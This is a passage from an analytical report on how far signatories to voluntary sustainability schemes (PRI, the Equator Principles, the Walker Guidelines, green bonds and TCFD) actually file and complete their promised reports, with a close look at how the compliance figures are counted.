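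In 2024, mandatory reports tended to arrive later than voluntary ones. When the reporting window closed to most signatories in late July, PRI had received 1,027 mandatory reports and 1,568 voluntary ones. The final counts were 1,424 and 1,627. So about 28% of the mandatory reports arrived after that point, presumably under extensions, compared with under 4% of the voluntary ones. The investors that had to report that year were largely newcomers and those with a poor record from 2023. They may have needed more time to collect their data, or they may have put the work off until PRI insisted.

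In 2025 PRI announced that investors had completed 98% of mandatory submissions and that the year's group of more than 4,000 reporting investors was its largest ever. Most of them had little to complete. One of the two compulsory modules was a statement from senior leadership, and the other had two questions, with tick boxes and short answers, about which other frameworks the investor reports to. For investors that had reported in 2023 or 2024, 95% of the questions in the full framework were also already filled in with their earlier answers.

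The increase from 78% to 98% is what one would expect if the cost of reporting deters some firms from doing it. PRI had the same power to delist them in both years. The comparison would be more convincing if PRI had published a 2023 figure that excluded investors in their grace period.

PRI cut its questions from 240 to 40 for 2026, according to *PRI slashes reporting burden to preserve code relevance among signatories*. David Atkin, then its chief executive, said the overhead had been "disproportionate to the value of the effort". A consultancy's guide, *PRI's 2026 Reporting Framework Arrives*, describes reporting as mandatory for all established signatories for the first time since 2023, presumably because the two short modules of 2025 no longer suffice. The 2026 filing rate will therefore be a better test of compliance than the 98%, since investors can't meet their duty by ticking a few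 boxes.

### Leaving PRI, and being made to leave

The number of signatories leaving PRI has risen. The PRI (2023) annual report lists 269 departures in the year to March 2023, up from 134 the year before. In the year to March 2025, 429 signatories left, or 8.2% of the total, and 344 joined. PRI considers this departure rate normal because the historic range is 4% to 10%. The departures include investors that merged, stopped paying the fee, withdrew by choice or failed to report, so the increase can't be attributed to missing reports.

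PRI also penalizes signatories that report but do too little. Under its *Signatory Accountability Rules*, an investor needs a responsible investment policy covering more than half of its assets, staff to carry it out, and oversight by senior people. PRI puts an investor that falls short on a confidential list and works with it for two years before considering removing it as a signatory.

Between 2018 and September 2024, PRI approached 389 signatories about their shortcomings, and 87% went on to meet the requirements. It delisted seven, which together managed about $17 billion. All PRI signatories together managed $139.6 trillion in March 2025.

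PRI presents the small number as a sign that its support works, and 87% is a high success rate. But investors can also leave before PRI expels them. Of the 165 signatories on the first list, in 2018, PRI delisted five for missing the requirements. Another 23 withdrew or lost their membership for not reporting, according to IPE, a pensions magazine, and five more avoided delisting on appeal. When an investor withdraws, PRI does not publicly disclose that it had fallen short. Counting only the official expulsions would miss 23 of the 28 departures.

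The threat of delisting should matter more if clients care about membership. Jessop (2020), in *Five groups ousted from UN-backed responsible investment list*, reported that asset managers increasingly saw membership as crucial when they competed for pension funds' money. This gives them a commercial reason to file their reports. Many small companies in the Global Compact probably have no such reason. Membership records don't include client withdrawals, so they can't show whether pension funds punish managers for failing to report. To find out, researchers would need to compare the money that clients withdrew from delisted managers with withdrawals from similar managers that stayed.

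### What a filed report leaves unknown

Neither scheme checks whether a filed report is accurate. The UN Global Compact's *The Communication on Progress* disclaims any responsibility for accuracy, and PRI says it does not check because it is not a regulator. PRI suggests that investors hire an outside party to check their data, but does not require it. PRI relies on investors' own answers even to judge whether they meet its minimum requirements, so an investor that falsely claimed to have a policy could stay off the confidential list.

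Many companies remain in the Global Compact while doing little of what it is meant to encourage. According to a September 2017 report described by Colby, more than a third of participating companies had set no measurable sustainability targets, and only 55% monitored their progress. Just 29% had studied whether their policies had any effect outside the company. Companies can evidently satisfy the reporting rule without knowing whether their policies work, as decoupling predicts.

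The form of the reports makes them hard to compare. In Switzerland and Liechtenstein, about 37.5% of the 178 submissions in 2025 were companies' own sustainability reports, which don't follow the Global Compact's questionnaire. PRI's common questions are easier to compare, but investors can reuse their old answers. In 2024, 77% of signatories found all of their 2023 responses already filled in, and the average time spent in the reporting tool fell from 104 minutes to 67. Much of the time saving was no doubt sensible, since a firm's policies may not change from year to year. But a reader can't tell whether an investor reviewed an unchanged answer or resubmitted it without checking.

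Under the 2025 rules, an investor could also ask PRI to withhold from publication every answer outside the two short modules, for example where publication would break local law. PRI expected to grant such requests only rarely. If PRI agrees, the investor has still reported, but the public sees little of the report.

Unintentional errors can also remain in the record because both organizations limit corrections. The UN Global Compact may let a company amend its report within ten days of submitting it. PRI accepts no changes after the reporting window closes, even if an investor finds an error in its own report.

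## Checks of bank reports under the Equator Principles

The Global Compact and PRI publish figures on who has reported, but these give little information about what the reports leave out. For the Equator Principles, outsiders have read the banks' reports and counted the missing items. Most of these checks come from BankTrack, a Dutch campaign group that has pressed these banks to stop financing new fossil fuel projects. BankTrack has an interest in finding fault, but anyone can repeat its counts because it works from what the banks publish.

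### What Principle 10 requires

Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in June 2003, after growing criticism of the projects they financed. The standard at first covered only project finance, in which a lender expects to be repaid from the revenue of the project itself, such as a new dam or pipeline. A bank puts each project in Category A (potentially serious and irreversible harm), B (limited harm) or C (little or no harm). It promises not to lend if the client can't or won't comply with the principles.

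The banks added a reporting duty, Principle 10, when they revised the standard in 2006. The latest two revisions expanded it.

| Version | What a bank must publish each year | Project names |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Nothing | Not required |
| 2006 | Number of deals screened in each risk category, and some information on implementation | Not required |
| 2013 | Number of completed deals by category, sector, region and type of country, whether each had an independent review, and information on implementation | Required for project finance, if the client consents |
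| 2020 | As in 2013, plus loans that refinance or acquire a project | Required for project finance and encouraged for corporate loans, if the client consents |

The 2006 reporting requirement was very light. Guidance from the Equator Principles included a model of the minimum report, a table showing one project in Category A, two in B and three in C. A bank could meet the requirement by publishing such a table with a short account of its procedures. It could publish the report anywhere and didn't have to send the scheme a link.

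If a bank reports three Category A projects in Asia without naming them, people living beside a planned dam can't tell whether theirs is one of them. A bank need not publish the dam's name if it finances the dam through an ordinary loan to the company building it. In its *EPA response to feedback received during review of EPs* (2019), the Equator Principles Association listed named reporting of these corporate loans among the advice it had adopted in the new version of the principles, but according to the Equator Principles' *EPFI Reporting Database*, the new version only encourages it.

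### The delisting rule

The banks formed an association on 1 July 2010 and adopted rules for removing members. In *New rules for Equator Principles, but no new commitments from banks* (2010), BankTrack welcomed the idea of delisting but objected to the grounds for it. A bank could lose its membership only for failing to report or failing to pay the annual fee, so a bank that reported and paid could ignore the environmental standards and remain a member.

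By 2022 the Equator Principles Association had a timetable for dealing with late reports. It sent a reminder to a bank that was one month late and a final warning after two months, with copies to the bank's chief executive and the scheme's steering committee. It delisted the bank after four months, or after three if the bank had received more than one final warning in the previous three calendar years. A delisted bank could regain membership by going through the adoption procedure again.

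It is unclear how often the association has used this power. The Equator Principles Association's *Activity Report 2022* mentions two departures that year, both by institutions that left voluntarily because they no longer offered the kinds of finance the principles cover. The scheme's website now lists past signatories with the year each left and its delisting category, so a researcher could count the removals for not reporting.

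### Most banks file something

The most pessimistic figure on filing is the least well documented. The lawyers Christopher Langdon and Claudia O'Brien cited critics' estimate that around 40% of banks had historically failed to meet their reporting obligations in IJGlobal's *Putting some bite into the Equator Principles*, written shortly before a revision expected in 2012. They didn't name the critics or say which years and failures the estimate covered.

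Langdon and O'Brien also did their own survey of the banks' most recent reports. Every bank gave the number of projects it had financed under the principles. Few described how the principles affected their lending decisions, and even fewer gave a concrete example. Banks in the Americas were less likely to give details than banks in Asia and Africa. The critics' 40% figure and the survey could both be right if reporting had improved since the delisting rule, or if the critics had counted reports with little detail as failures. Langdon and O'Brien thought very little reporting was enough to avoid delisting.

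BankTrack's *The Equator Principles and Transparency* gives a better-documented figure. In December 2015 the group checked for 2014 reports on the scheme's website and the banks' own websites. Five of the 82 members were in their grace period, so 77 owed a report. BankTrack found 67 of them up to date, or 87%. At least nine of the other ten had published something, since 76 of the 77 had reported their projects by risk category. Some of the ten had posted figures for 2013 or for part of 2014. Because BankTrack checked almost a year after the end of 2014, its figure can't show how many banks reported on time.

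The association caused some of the confusion. Its website had 28 wrong links to banks' reports and gave incorrect information on the reporting period for 28 banks. A reader who relied only on the website could easily have concluded that a bank had published nothing.

The same problem affects the figures for 2017. Geelen and Brightwell, who worked for BankTrack, found that 57 banks had no report for that year on the scheme's website at the end of August 2018. By October the number had fallen to 17. Most of the 57 were evidently slow rather than unwilling, and some had already published the figures in their own reports. The 2022 rules gave each bank one of four deadlines, the last on 31 October. If similar deadlines applied in 2018, some of the 17 may not have been late. Geelen and Brightwell also didn't say how many banks owed a report, so their numbers don't give a filing rate.

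More recently, filing seems to have been almost universal. The association's report for 2022 lacked data for only three institutions, when the scheme had 138 members. It didn't explain why their data was missing, and new members are allowed to leave out the number of deals in their first year.

### Fewer banks name their projects

The reports look much worse on closer reading. The principles asked for a separate table for each type of finance, but the 2014 check found that only 38 of the 77 banks broke their deals down by type. So at most 49% of the reports could have been complete.

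Only 11 banks published project names for 2014. Together they named 106 of the total 640 project finance deals, or about 17%. The share may have been lower, because banks did not state the type of finance for another 396 deals. If all of those were project finance, the share was 10%.

The 17% figure measures how much the public could read, not how many banks broke their promise. Under the 2013 version of the principles, a bank had to send its project names to the association, which was supposed to publish them. In December 2015 the association's website had no list of names for 2014. A bank could have submitted every name on time and still appeared in BankTrack's count as having published none, so the association may be partly to blame for the low figure.

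By 2018 the website listed the names of deals, which allowed a fairer test. Geelen and Brightwell found that, of the 68 banks that had reported at least one project finance deal, 37 had named every deal and ten had named none. The other 21 had named some of their deals, and four of these banks had named fewer than half.

Geelen and Brightwell also calculated a share across all deals, using a denominator that favours the campaigners' case. They counted 638 names for 1,137 deals and concluded that banks had named just over half. But 257 of those deals were advisory work or corporate loans, which banks didn't have to name. As a share of the 880 project finance deals, the figure is 72.5%, or slightly less if some of the names belonged to other kinds of deal. This higher figure is closer to a measure of whether banks did what they had promised, though the lower one is a fair description of how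 much of the lending under the principles the public can identify.

| Question | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Was the bank's 2014 report up to date? | 67 of 77 banks | 87% |
| Did it break deals down by type of finance? | 38 of 77 banks | 49% |
| How many 2014 project finance deals could the public find by name? | 106 of 640 deals | 17% |
| Did the bank name every project finance deal? (2018 check) | 37 of 68 banks | 54% |
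| How many project finance deals had names? (2018 check) | Up to 638 of 880 deals | 72.5% |

In a single year, 87% of the banks reported and the banks named 17% of their projects, so a defender and a critic could each cite an accurate figure.

Later figures show little improvement. BankTrack's *Equator Principles Financial Institutions' reporting requirements* (2023) has a table, last updated in August 2023, of how many deals each bank reported and how many it named in its latest and earlier reporting periods. Roughly 90 banks had at least one project finance deal in their latest period. About half of them named every deal, much as in 2018, but the share that named none had risen from 15% to a little over 20%. The Chinese lender Industrial Bank named none of the 100 deals it reported for 2022, while Société Générale named all 42 of its deals.

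The association's own data for 2022 support this finding. Of 632 power-sector deals, 403 (64%) had a project name. The 632 deals include corporate loans, for which names were optional, so the share for project finance may have been higher.

### Is client consent the reason?

Banks may omit a project's name if the client refuses consent, or for certain legal reasons. The association's 2022 report described the duty to name projects as depending on the bank asking for permission and the client giving it, so a bank that never asks can't properly rely on the consent exception.

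Ten of the lenders to the Dakota Access Pipeline named it, but Natixis of France and Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation of Japan did not. A blanket refusal can't explain this difference. Once ten banks had named the pipeline, the loan was public, so the other two hid only their own part in it by leaving it out.

They had a motive to hide it, because the pipeline had become controversial. In November 2016 more than 500 organisations called on banks to halt the loan. But both banks usually named their deals. According to BankTrack, Sumitomo Mitsui named 57 of its 64 project finance deals for 2016, and Natixis named 15 of 18 in the period before its 2017 report. The two banks may have wanted to avoid publicity, or asked for permission and received no answer. Geelen and Brightwell concluded that some banks were making less effort than others to get consent. That is plausible, but this one case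 isn't enough to prove it.

Client refusals are a less plausible explanation when a bank names none of its many deals. Suppose each client refuses consent independently, with a probability of 27.5%, the share of unnamed deals in the 2018 check. The chance that a bank names none of its deals would then be 27.5% with one deal, about 1 in 600 with five, and practically zero with 32. Banco Mercantil del Norte of Mexico had 32 deals in that check and named none. Half of the ten banks that named none had three deals or fewer, so client refusals could plausibly explain their results.

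Clients of the same bank often come from one country and face the same laws, so they aren't fully independent. But if the law were the obstacle to naming deals, other banks in that country should name equally few. Lloyds named none of its 31 project finance deals over seven reporting periods up to 2022, while NatWest, also British, named ten of its 11 in 2022 alone. In Taiwan that year, E.SUN named all eight of its deals and Taipei Fubon none of its ten. The banks' clients or projects might differ in some relevant way, but a bank-wide policy of not naming projects seems a simpler explanation.

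Banks can also change their policies on naming deals. Bancolombia named none of its 22 deals in the two periods up to the end of 2017. From 2018 onwards it named every deal, which suggests that the decision was the bank's rather than its clients'.

BankTrack proposes making publication of the name a condition of the loan. The bank would then obtain consent at the start, when it has the most influence over the client. If only one bank required this, it might lose some business to less demanding lenders, so a rule for all members would probably work better. Such a rule still couldn't override a law that forbids disclosure.

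The 2022 rules required banks to justify missing names, but some recent reports contain little more than a number. The entry for *Lloyds Banking Group Plc (2025)* on the Equator Principles' website says that the bank did not disclose 25 projects "as per the disclosure conditions" in the annex to the principles. *KfW IPEX-Bank GmbH (2025)* uses the same sentence, with the figure 6 in one of its tables. The sentence does not specify which exemption the bank is claiming.

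### How the banks and the association have responded

The banks' main defence is confidentiality. The association's rules state that most members are commercial institutions with a duty to keep clients' affairs confidential. Langdon and O'Brien accepted that this made banks hesitant to disclose, but pointed out that they could describe their policies or successful projects without revealing anything confidential. The scheme's guidance had already suggested anonymous case studies, including one of a deal that the bank had turned down.

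Langdon and O'Brien also argued that poor reporting made the principles look less effective than they were, because it left campaigners free to judge the scheme by a few controversial projects. A strategic review for the association in 2011 found that banks did assess environmental risks but failed to report on the assessments. One consultant described a mining client that at first "did not even know what the word environmental meant" and was now changing its methods to obtain finance. This is evidence that the principles influenced some projects, though it comes largely from mining companies and from consultants who earn money from such work.

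The association has acted on some complaints. Geelen and Brightwell found in 2018 that banks had reported one bauxite mine in Guinea under four different names, and that one bank might file a pipeline under "Oil & Gas" and another under "Infrastructure". The following year the association said that one bank in each lending group would take the lead on consistent naming. BankTrack launched a searchable database of projects in 2020, partly because older reports had been deleted from the scheme's website. The association published its own database in 2021, covering projects from 2020 onwards. BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) calls this a welcome improvement but still describes project naming as patchy.

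Public pressure may have helped here, though the association was also introducing a new version of the principles at the time. The association's capacity was small. In 2022 its secretariat had four part-time staff, equivalent to 1.75 full-time posts, who reviewed and published all members' reports, answered enquiries and ran the website, among other duties.

### Accuracy and conduct

In 2026 the Equator Principles office still confirms only that a bank has filed the required minimum. It doesn't verify the data. Langdon and O'Brien had reported that the association intended to develop a common standard for auditing implementation. The closest current equivalent is an independent review, which every full signatory must undertake at least once every three years. According to the Equator Principles, the review uses a sample of deals to check whether the bank's procedures fulfil the ten principles,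 and the bank includes a summary in its annual report. This gives readers some assurance about procedures, but it doesn't confirm the number of deals or explain why a name is missing.

Even a complete report gives readers little information about what happened at a project. Banks state how many projects they placed in each risk category, but the 2013 version of the principles didn't require them to give the category of each named project. A campaigner who suspected a bank of avoiding a full assessment by classing a destructive dam as low-risk couldn't check this from the report.

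In 2020, BankTrack examined conduct by studying 37 projects that banks had financed under the principles, all in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. The principles call for consultation with affected people and a channel for their complaints. In 24 of the 37 projects, BankTrack could not find evidence that both existed, and in 16 it found evidence of neither. Some of these arrangements may have existed without public evidence, and a sample of high-risk projects can't represent all projects financed under the principles, though consultation matters most in high-risk projects. In a 2014 paper subtitled *Ten Teenage Years of Implementation and a Search for Outcome*, Olaf Weber and Emmanuel Acheta also looked beyond whether banks filed reports.

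People harmed by a project have had no central body where they can complain about a bank. BankTrack raised this in a formal complaint in April 2023, and UN human rights experts expressed concern about it in a letter to the scheme's chief executive in June 2024. The scheme replied that it considered its obligations met. It therefore has a clear procedure, with dates and warnings, for banks that file no report, but no comparable procedure for allegations that a bank broke the environmental standard.

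### Departures since 2024

The scheme had 126 signatories in June 2026, down from 138. More than twelve institutions may have left, since others joined in the meantime, such as Commerzbank in April 2025. New members must also now sign up as a whole banking group, according to the Equator Principles' *Becoming a Signatory to the EPs*, which makes counts from different years slightly harder to compare.

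The association dissolved in 2024, and its members became signatories to the principles under a new legal structure. FMO (2024), the Dutch development bank, said in January that this change had led it to reconsider its membership and that European and national rules increasingly overlapped with the principles. JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America had left by March. Nordea left in April 2026, saying it had fully integrated environmental and social issues into its own risk management.

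These banks don't appear to have left the Equator Principles because they couldn't meet the reporting duty. In BankTrack's figures for 2022, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and FMO named all their project finance deals, and Citi named four out of five. Bank of America listed more names than it had project finance deals, presumably because it included other loans. Nordea reported no project finance deals from 2017 to 2022, so it had nothing to name.

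Deals within the scheme's scope rose by 25% in 2024 despite the departures, according to the Equator Principles (2025). But the public no longer gets new reports from several banks that had named nearly all their projects. Lloyds, which named none for years, is still a signatory in good standing. The former members' old reports remain in the scheme's database, marked with an asterisk, but any new project they finance will appear there only if another lender names it.

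## Checks of reports in private equity, green bonds and climate disclosure

Campaigners had to check the Equator Principles banks' reports from the outside, whereas the British private equity industry organises its own yearly check. Green bonds and climate disclosures have had less regular checks, and neither scheme makes companies correct the problems that checkers find.

### What the Walker Guidelines require

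Private equity firms buy companies with their investors' money, own them for some years and then sell them. In 2007 British politicians, trade unions and newspapers criticised the industry for secrecy, and a parliamentary committee held hearings. The industry's trade body, now UK Private Capital, was then called the British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association (BVCA). According to UK Private Capital's *The Walker Guidelines and Private Equity Reporting Group*, it responded by asking Sir David Walker to review how much the firms disclosed. He published voluntary guidelines that November.

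The guidelines apply to large British companies that private equity firms control, known as portfolio companies. Under the current size test, a company must have been worth more than £500 million when the firm bought it. It must also employ over 1,000 people in the UK, or have revenues above £200 million with half of them from the UK. The company then has three duties:

- to publish an annual report on its website within six months of its year-end, and a mid-year update within three months of mid-year
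- to include information in the annual report that the law requires only of listed companies, such as details of its environmental policies, and to say who owns it
- to supply data for a yearly study of the industry's performance by the accountants EY

The private equity firms have a lighter duty. They must describe their leadership, investments and types of investor on their own websites.

Under "comply or explain", a company can skip a requirement if it publishes its reasons. Companies have seldom done so. Mondaq's *Guidelines Monitoring Group publishes seventh report on Walker Guidelines conformity* noted that in 2014 no portfolio company had explained its non-compliance.

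### How the yearly review works

The Private Equity Reporting Group, which has a majority of independent members, has reviewed compliance every year since 2008. The accounting firm PwC reads a sample of annual reports for the group and compares them with those of large listed companies. The group then writes to the owners about what needs improving, and a company whose report falls short can publish the missing information in an addendum.

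The Guidelines Monitoring Group's *Third report* (2010), published under the group's earlier name, describes one such review. PwC checked 32 of the 55 companies covered against fourteen criteria. The group judged five of the 32 unsatisfactory overall. After it spoke to their owners, all five corrected their disclosures, and the group declared that all 32 had met the requirements.

The companies' review history mattered a good deal:

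| Review history | Companies | Unsatisfactory at first in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Never reviewed before | 6 | 2 |
| Unsatisfactory in 2009 | 8 | 3 |
| Compliant in 2008 or 2009 | 18 | 0 |

We would expect this if companies learn from being checked. Five of the eight that had done badly in 2009 were acceptable a year later. But the eighteen with a clean record may have been better reporters from the start.

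A report could pass overall without containing every item. The reviewers recorded 21 failures on individual criteria, six of them on social and community issues, so between six and 21 companies missed at least one item. Between 11 and 26 of the 32 reports (34% to 81%) were therefore complete at the first attempt, whereas the group found 84% of companies satisfactory.

The group also compared portfolio companies with the 350 largest listed companies. It found that 94% of portfolio companies met the requirements for disclosing performance indicators, compared with 88% of listed companies. On this item at least, companies reporting under a voluntary scheme did no worse than companies with stricter legal duties, although the industry set up the group that made the comparison.

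### Compliance from 2009 to 2025

The private equity firms improved fastest. Only half of the 32 participating firms complied fully in the first review, according to Private Funds CFO's *Private equity firms struggle to comply with Walker rules*. A year later, all 34 participants did. They may have needed little more than a reminder, since adding a few paragraphs to a website takes little effort.

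The portfolio companies' record is less steady. *Walker report shows transparency issues linger* (Murray, 2014) reported that all 25 sampled companies met a good or excellent standard, though some companies had failed to publish reports or supply data as required. The share rated good or excellent fell from 95% in 2015 to 57% in 2016, according to Private Funds CFO's *UK PE portfolio companies’ reporting falls short*. The reporting group blamed the fall mainly on newcomers, which made up nearly half of the 2016 sample.

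Private equity firms sell companies after a few years, so new ones keep entering the scheme and it can't rely on a stable group with reporting experience. Later results come from Mondaq's *PERG publishes report on conformity with Walker Guidelines* for 2018, Shearman & Sterling's *Private Equity* (2020) for 2019, and UK Private Capital's *Record number of firms comply with private equity financial reporting* (2024) and *Private equity backed businesses show increased standards of disclosure and compliance* (2025). The 10% in the table is from Travers Smith.

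| Year of review | Met none of the duties | Sampled reports rated good or better | Annual report on time | Mid-year update on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7% | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| 2019 | 7% | 53% | 80% | 68% |
| 2024 | 10% | 43% | 81% | 85% |
| 2025 | 11% | 56% | 74% | 84% |

The share of companies that met none of the duties was highest in 2023, at 14%, according to Macfarlanes' *PERG publishes 16th annual report on Walker Guidelines compliance*.

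The quality ratings are a weak guide to whether reports got better or worse. The 2025 sample had 27 companies, so the rise from 43% to 56% amounts to three or four companies and could easily be chance. The standard also rises over time. As Macfarlanes explained, the group grades against listed companies, whose reports keep improving, so a disclosure rated "good" three years ago may now rate only as "basic".

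### What the 2025 figures count

The latest review found that 87 of the 98 companies it covered had complied. The other 11, including the gym chain PureGym, the waste company Biffa and the transport operator Arriva, had met none of the requirements despite repeated requests.

A company could be counted among the 87 without meeting every requirement. Only 74% of all companies, or about 73, published an annual report on time, so roughly 14 of the 87 must have been late. At least ten of them supplied no data to EY. Travers Smith was more exact about the equivalent figure for 2024, 81 out of 90, writing that these companies had complied "at least in part".

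The compliance rate for supplying data is also generous. EY's *Annual report on the performance of portfolio companies, XVIII* (2025) put it at 88%, or 86 of 98 companies. The 86 include 77 for which EY received data, four that explained why they sent nothing and five that had a first-year exemption. Excluding the exempt companies and counting only those with data gives a rate of 77 out of 93, or 83%.

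UK Private Capital also reported that 100% of the sampled companies were "ultimately compliant". The group presumably sampled only companies that were already cooperating, because a random sample of 27 from all 98 would have had about a 2% chance of missing all eleven failures. Of the 27, twenty had everything required in the annual report itself and seven needed an addendum. If the other cooperating companies did equally well, about 64 of the 98, or two-thirds, published a complete annual report at the first attempt.

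The scheme avoids the Global Compact's worst denominator problem. Size and ownership determine whether a company is in scope, so a company that refuses to report stays in the count. The early reviews were less strict because they also covered volunteers, which could be removed from the count. In 2010 the group dropped Autobahn Tank & Rast, a German motorway services company, from the voluntary list after its owner confirmed that it did not fully comply with the British requirements.

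### Did review, small numbers or the threat of law produce the result?

Year after year, nine out of ten companies did at least part of what was asked, which is a good result for a voluntary scheme. The yearly review probably helped, since companies corrected specific omissions after the group pointed them out and seem unlikely to have done so otherwise. Such follow-up is possible because the membership is small. The group can telephone the 65 firms that own the 98 companies, whereas the Global Compact receives over 11,000 reports a year.

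But review can't be the whole explanation, because the group reviews all the companies, yet every company that met no requirements in 2018, 2023, 2024 or 2025 had an owner outside the BVCA. In 2017, when a fifth of the sample did not comply, Debevoise's *European Funds Comment nonfinancial reporting* (2017) reported that every sampled company with a BVCA owner had complied. Unlike non-members, members answer to this trade body, which asks them to state each year that they and their companies conform. Still, firms choose whether to join the BVCA, and those willing to publish may be the ones that join.

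The 11% may reflect a gap in the scheme's coverage rather than broken commitments, because owners that never joined the BVCA may never have promised to follow the guidelines. All companies with member owners followed the guidelines at least in part in 2025. Even firms that take part can word their promises cautiously. In its *Walker Report 2025*, the private equity firm KKR writes that it "aims to conform" and works with its companies to "encourage conformity".

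The group's only real sanction is to publicly name the companies that fail and their owners. This has had no obvious effect on the number of failures, which was 11 in 2023, nine in 2024 and 11 in 2025. One owner, the Canadian firm Onex, had two companies on the latest list.

The threat of regulation clearly led to the scheme, which the industry commissioned in 2007, the year of the parliamentary hearings. The trade body still values it for this reason. In its annual review, the BVCA (2024) wrote that questions from a parliamentary committee had shown the guidelines' "continuing value". But compliance did not collapse as the 2007 hearings receded, which suggests that fear of a law was not all that kept companies reporting. The share of complete failures doubled from 7% to 14% between 2018 and 2023, but the number of companies covered also grew, from 56 to 81, so the rise may reflect which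 companies came into scope.

Existing law may matter more than the threat of new law. The Companies Act already required companies to describe their business and its main risks, so the guidelines added to a report they had to write anyway. Macfarlanes, a law firm, asked why statutory disclosure shouldn't now be enough, and doubted how far outsiders rely on the extra information. If the firm is right, companies comply because the extra work is modest and someone they know asks them to do it, rather than because readers would penalise them for not disclosing.

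### Green bonds

A green bond is a loan to a company, bank or government on the understanding that the money will pay for environmental projects, such as wind farms. Investors depend on the issuer to tell them where the money went. Reporting on its use is therefore one of the core components of the voluntary Green Bond Principles, which also recommend that issuers report the environmental results. The Principles set no penalty for an issuer that publishes neither.

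The Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit that promotes the green bond market, has studied these reports roughly every two years. Its third study, *Post-issuance reporting in the green bond market 2021* (2021), covered bonds issued between late 2017 and early 2019, and most of the research took place in 2020. According to the organisation's *Post-issuance series*, reporting was "widespread", and issuers reported more often on how they used the money than on its environmental effects.

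The study's timing favours the issuers, because the newest bonds were at least nine months old when the main research began and the oldest had been on the market for more than two years. The study can therefore show whether investors eventually got a report, but it provides little evidence on whether the report arrived in time to be useful.

Such studies can measure the share of issuers that report or the share of money their bonds represent, and the two may differ widely. Suppose two large issuers sell bonds worth $400 million each and eight small ones sell $25 million each. If both large issuers and four of the small ones report, 60% of issuers have reported, but their bonds account for 90% of the money. The share of money is higher whenever small issuers report less often than large ones. It matters more to an investor who holds the whole market, while the share of issuers is closer to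 a filing rate.

The Climate Bonds Initiative and the consultancy SynTao Green Finance later examined China separately. Choi's *Chinese green bond issuers must improve disclosures* reported that Chinese issuers lagged behind their global peers in disclosing how they had used the money. The Climate Bonds Initiative's *Post-Issuance Reporting in China's Green Bond Market* found most documents in a single financial database, whereas the global study had usually relied on issuers' own websites. Easier access should have made Chinese reporting look better, so the difference in search methods is unlikely to explain the gap.

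These studies also define reporting broadly. In the China study, any public information relevant to a green bond after its sale counted as reporting. A short note that the proceeds went to "renewable energy" could count, and so could a table listing every wind farm and the amount spent on it. Even a detailed table doesn't show whether the issuer would have built the wind farms anyway with ordinary debt.

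### Climate disclosures and their supporters

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures had far more supporters than either scheme. The Financial Stability Board, a body of financial regulators and central banks, set it up in 2015 to work out what companies should tell investors about climate change. Its 2017 recommendations listed eleven disclosures in four areas: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. They include how the board oversees climate risk and how much greenhouse gas the company emits.

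More than 4,800 organisations had declared their support for the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures by the time it disbanded in October 2023. Supporters had no deadline for disclosing, and nobody removed those that disclosed nothing. Some supporters were regulators, governments and trade associations, which had no company reports to publish.

For its 2023 status report, the task force used software to search the reports of more than 1,300 large public companies for the eleven items. For the 2022 financial year, 58% of the companies disclosed at least five items, up from 18% two years earlier, but only 4% disclosed all eleven. Companies most often left out how well their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, which is arguably the item investors most need and also the hardest to work out.

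The task force chose its sample by industry and size, so the sample included companies that had never declared support. The results therefore don't show that 96% of supporters broke a promise. Part of the increase since 2020 may be due to the law, because some countries had begun to require these disclosures by 2022.

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, compared how much the task force's supporters disclosed in each of the four areas before and after the recommendations came out. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on thousands of sentences from climate disclosures that matched the recommendations, so that it could recognise which area a passage dealt with, if any. They then ran it on the supporting companies' reports.

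Disclosure had increased only slightly. Companies wrote mostly about governance and risk management, and much less about strategy, metrics and targets. The researchers called this cherry-picking, because a company can describe a board committee without revealing anything that would change its share price. They concluded that voluntary support was mostly cheap talk and that governments should make the disclosures compulsory.

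This kind of classifier detects topics but cannot check whether statements are true, and it may count a vague sentence about "monitoring climate risks" as much as a precise one. This would make companies look more open than they are. The classifier could also make them look less open, because companies often put emissions figures in tables, which a model trained on sentences may miss. Missed tables could exaggerate the shortage of disclosures about metrics, but they are a less convincing explanation for the shortage of disclosures about strategy, which companies normally describe in prose.

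The study also can't show what supporters would have disclosed without the task force. If a company was already writing about climate change when it declared support, a small increase in disclosure afterwards could reflect either good faith or indifference.

### The three schemes compared

| | Walker Guidelines | Green Bond Principles | Climate task force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Fuller annual report, mid-year update and data | Report on how the money was used | Eleven recommended disclosures |
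| Checker | Reporting group, every year, with PwC reading a sample | No official checker; occasional studies by the Climate Bonds Initiative | Task force's own sample until 2023; academics |
| Sanction | Public naming | None | None |
| Filing rate | 89% did at least part (2025) | "Widespread" for bonds issued from late 2017 to early 2019 | No count of supporters; 58% of sampled companies disclosed at least five items (2022) |
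| Completeness | 74% of sampled reports at first, 100% after addenda (2025) | Environmental results reported less often than use of money | 4% of sampled companies disclosed all eleven items (2022) |

The percentages can't be used to rank the schemes, because each has a different denominator, and none is strictly the number of signatories that owed a report. The reporting group counts companies above a certain size, whether or not their owners agreed to take part. The Climate Bonds Initiative counts bonds and their issuers, and the task force sampled large companies regardless of whether they supported it.

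The numerators differ as well. A portfolio company could count toward the 89% for private equity without publishing an annual report on time, whereas the 87% for Equator Principles banks counts those with up-to-date reports for 2014. The private equity completeness figure of 100% includes companies that added items after a reviewer told them what was missing. The companies in the task force's sample got no second attempt, and some of the eleven items, such as testing a strategy against several climate scenarios, take far more work than naming an owner.

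## What outside audits, sanctions and law change: chemicals, medicines and online platforms

Firms may fail to publish what they promised because no law requires them to, or because nobody checks and they face no penalty. If the problem is the lack of a law, a legal duty should close the reporting gap. If it is weak enforcement, audits and sanctions should narrow the gap even in a voluntary scheme, and a law that nobody enforces should achieve little.

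American chemical companies ran the same voluntary scheme first without outside auditors and then with them. Drug companies publish their payments to doctors under industry codes in most of Europe and under a law in the United States. A separate US law requires the results of clinical trials to be reported, but for years the government hardly enforced it. The EU has brought a voluntary code for online platforms under its main platform law. Studies of the chemical scheme measure pollution and accidents, so they are evidence about companies' conduct but not about whether they published reports.

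### How Responsible Care worked

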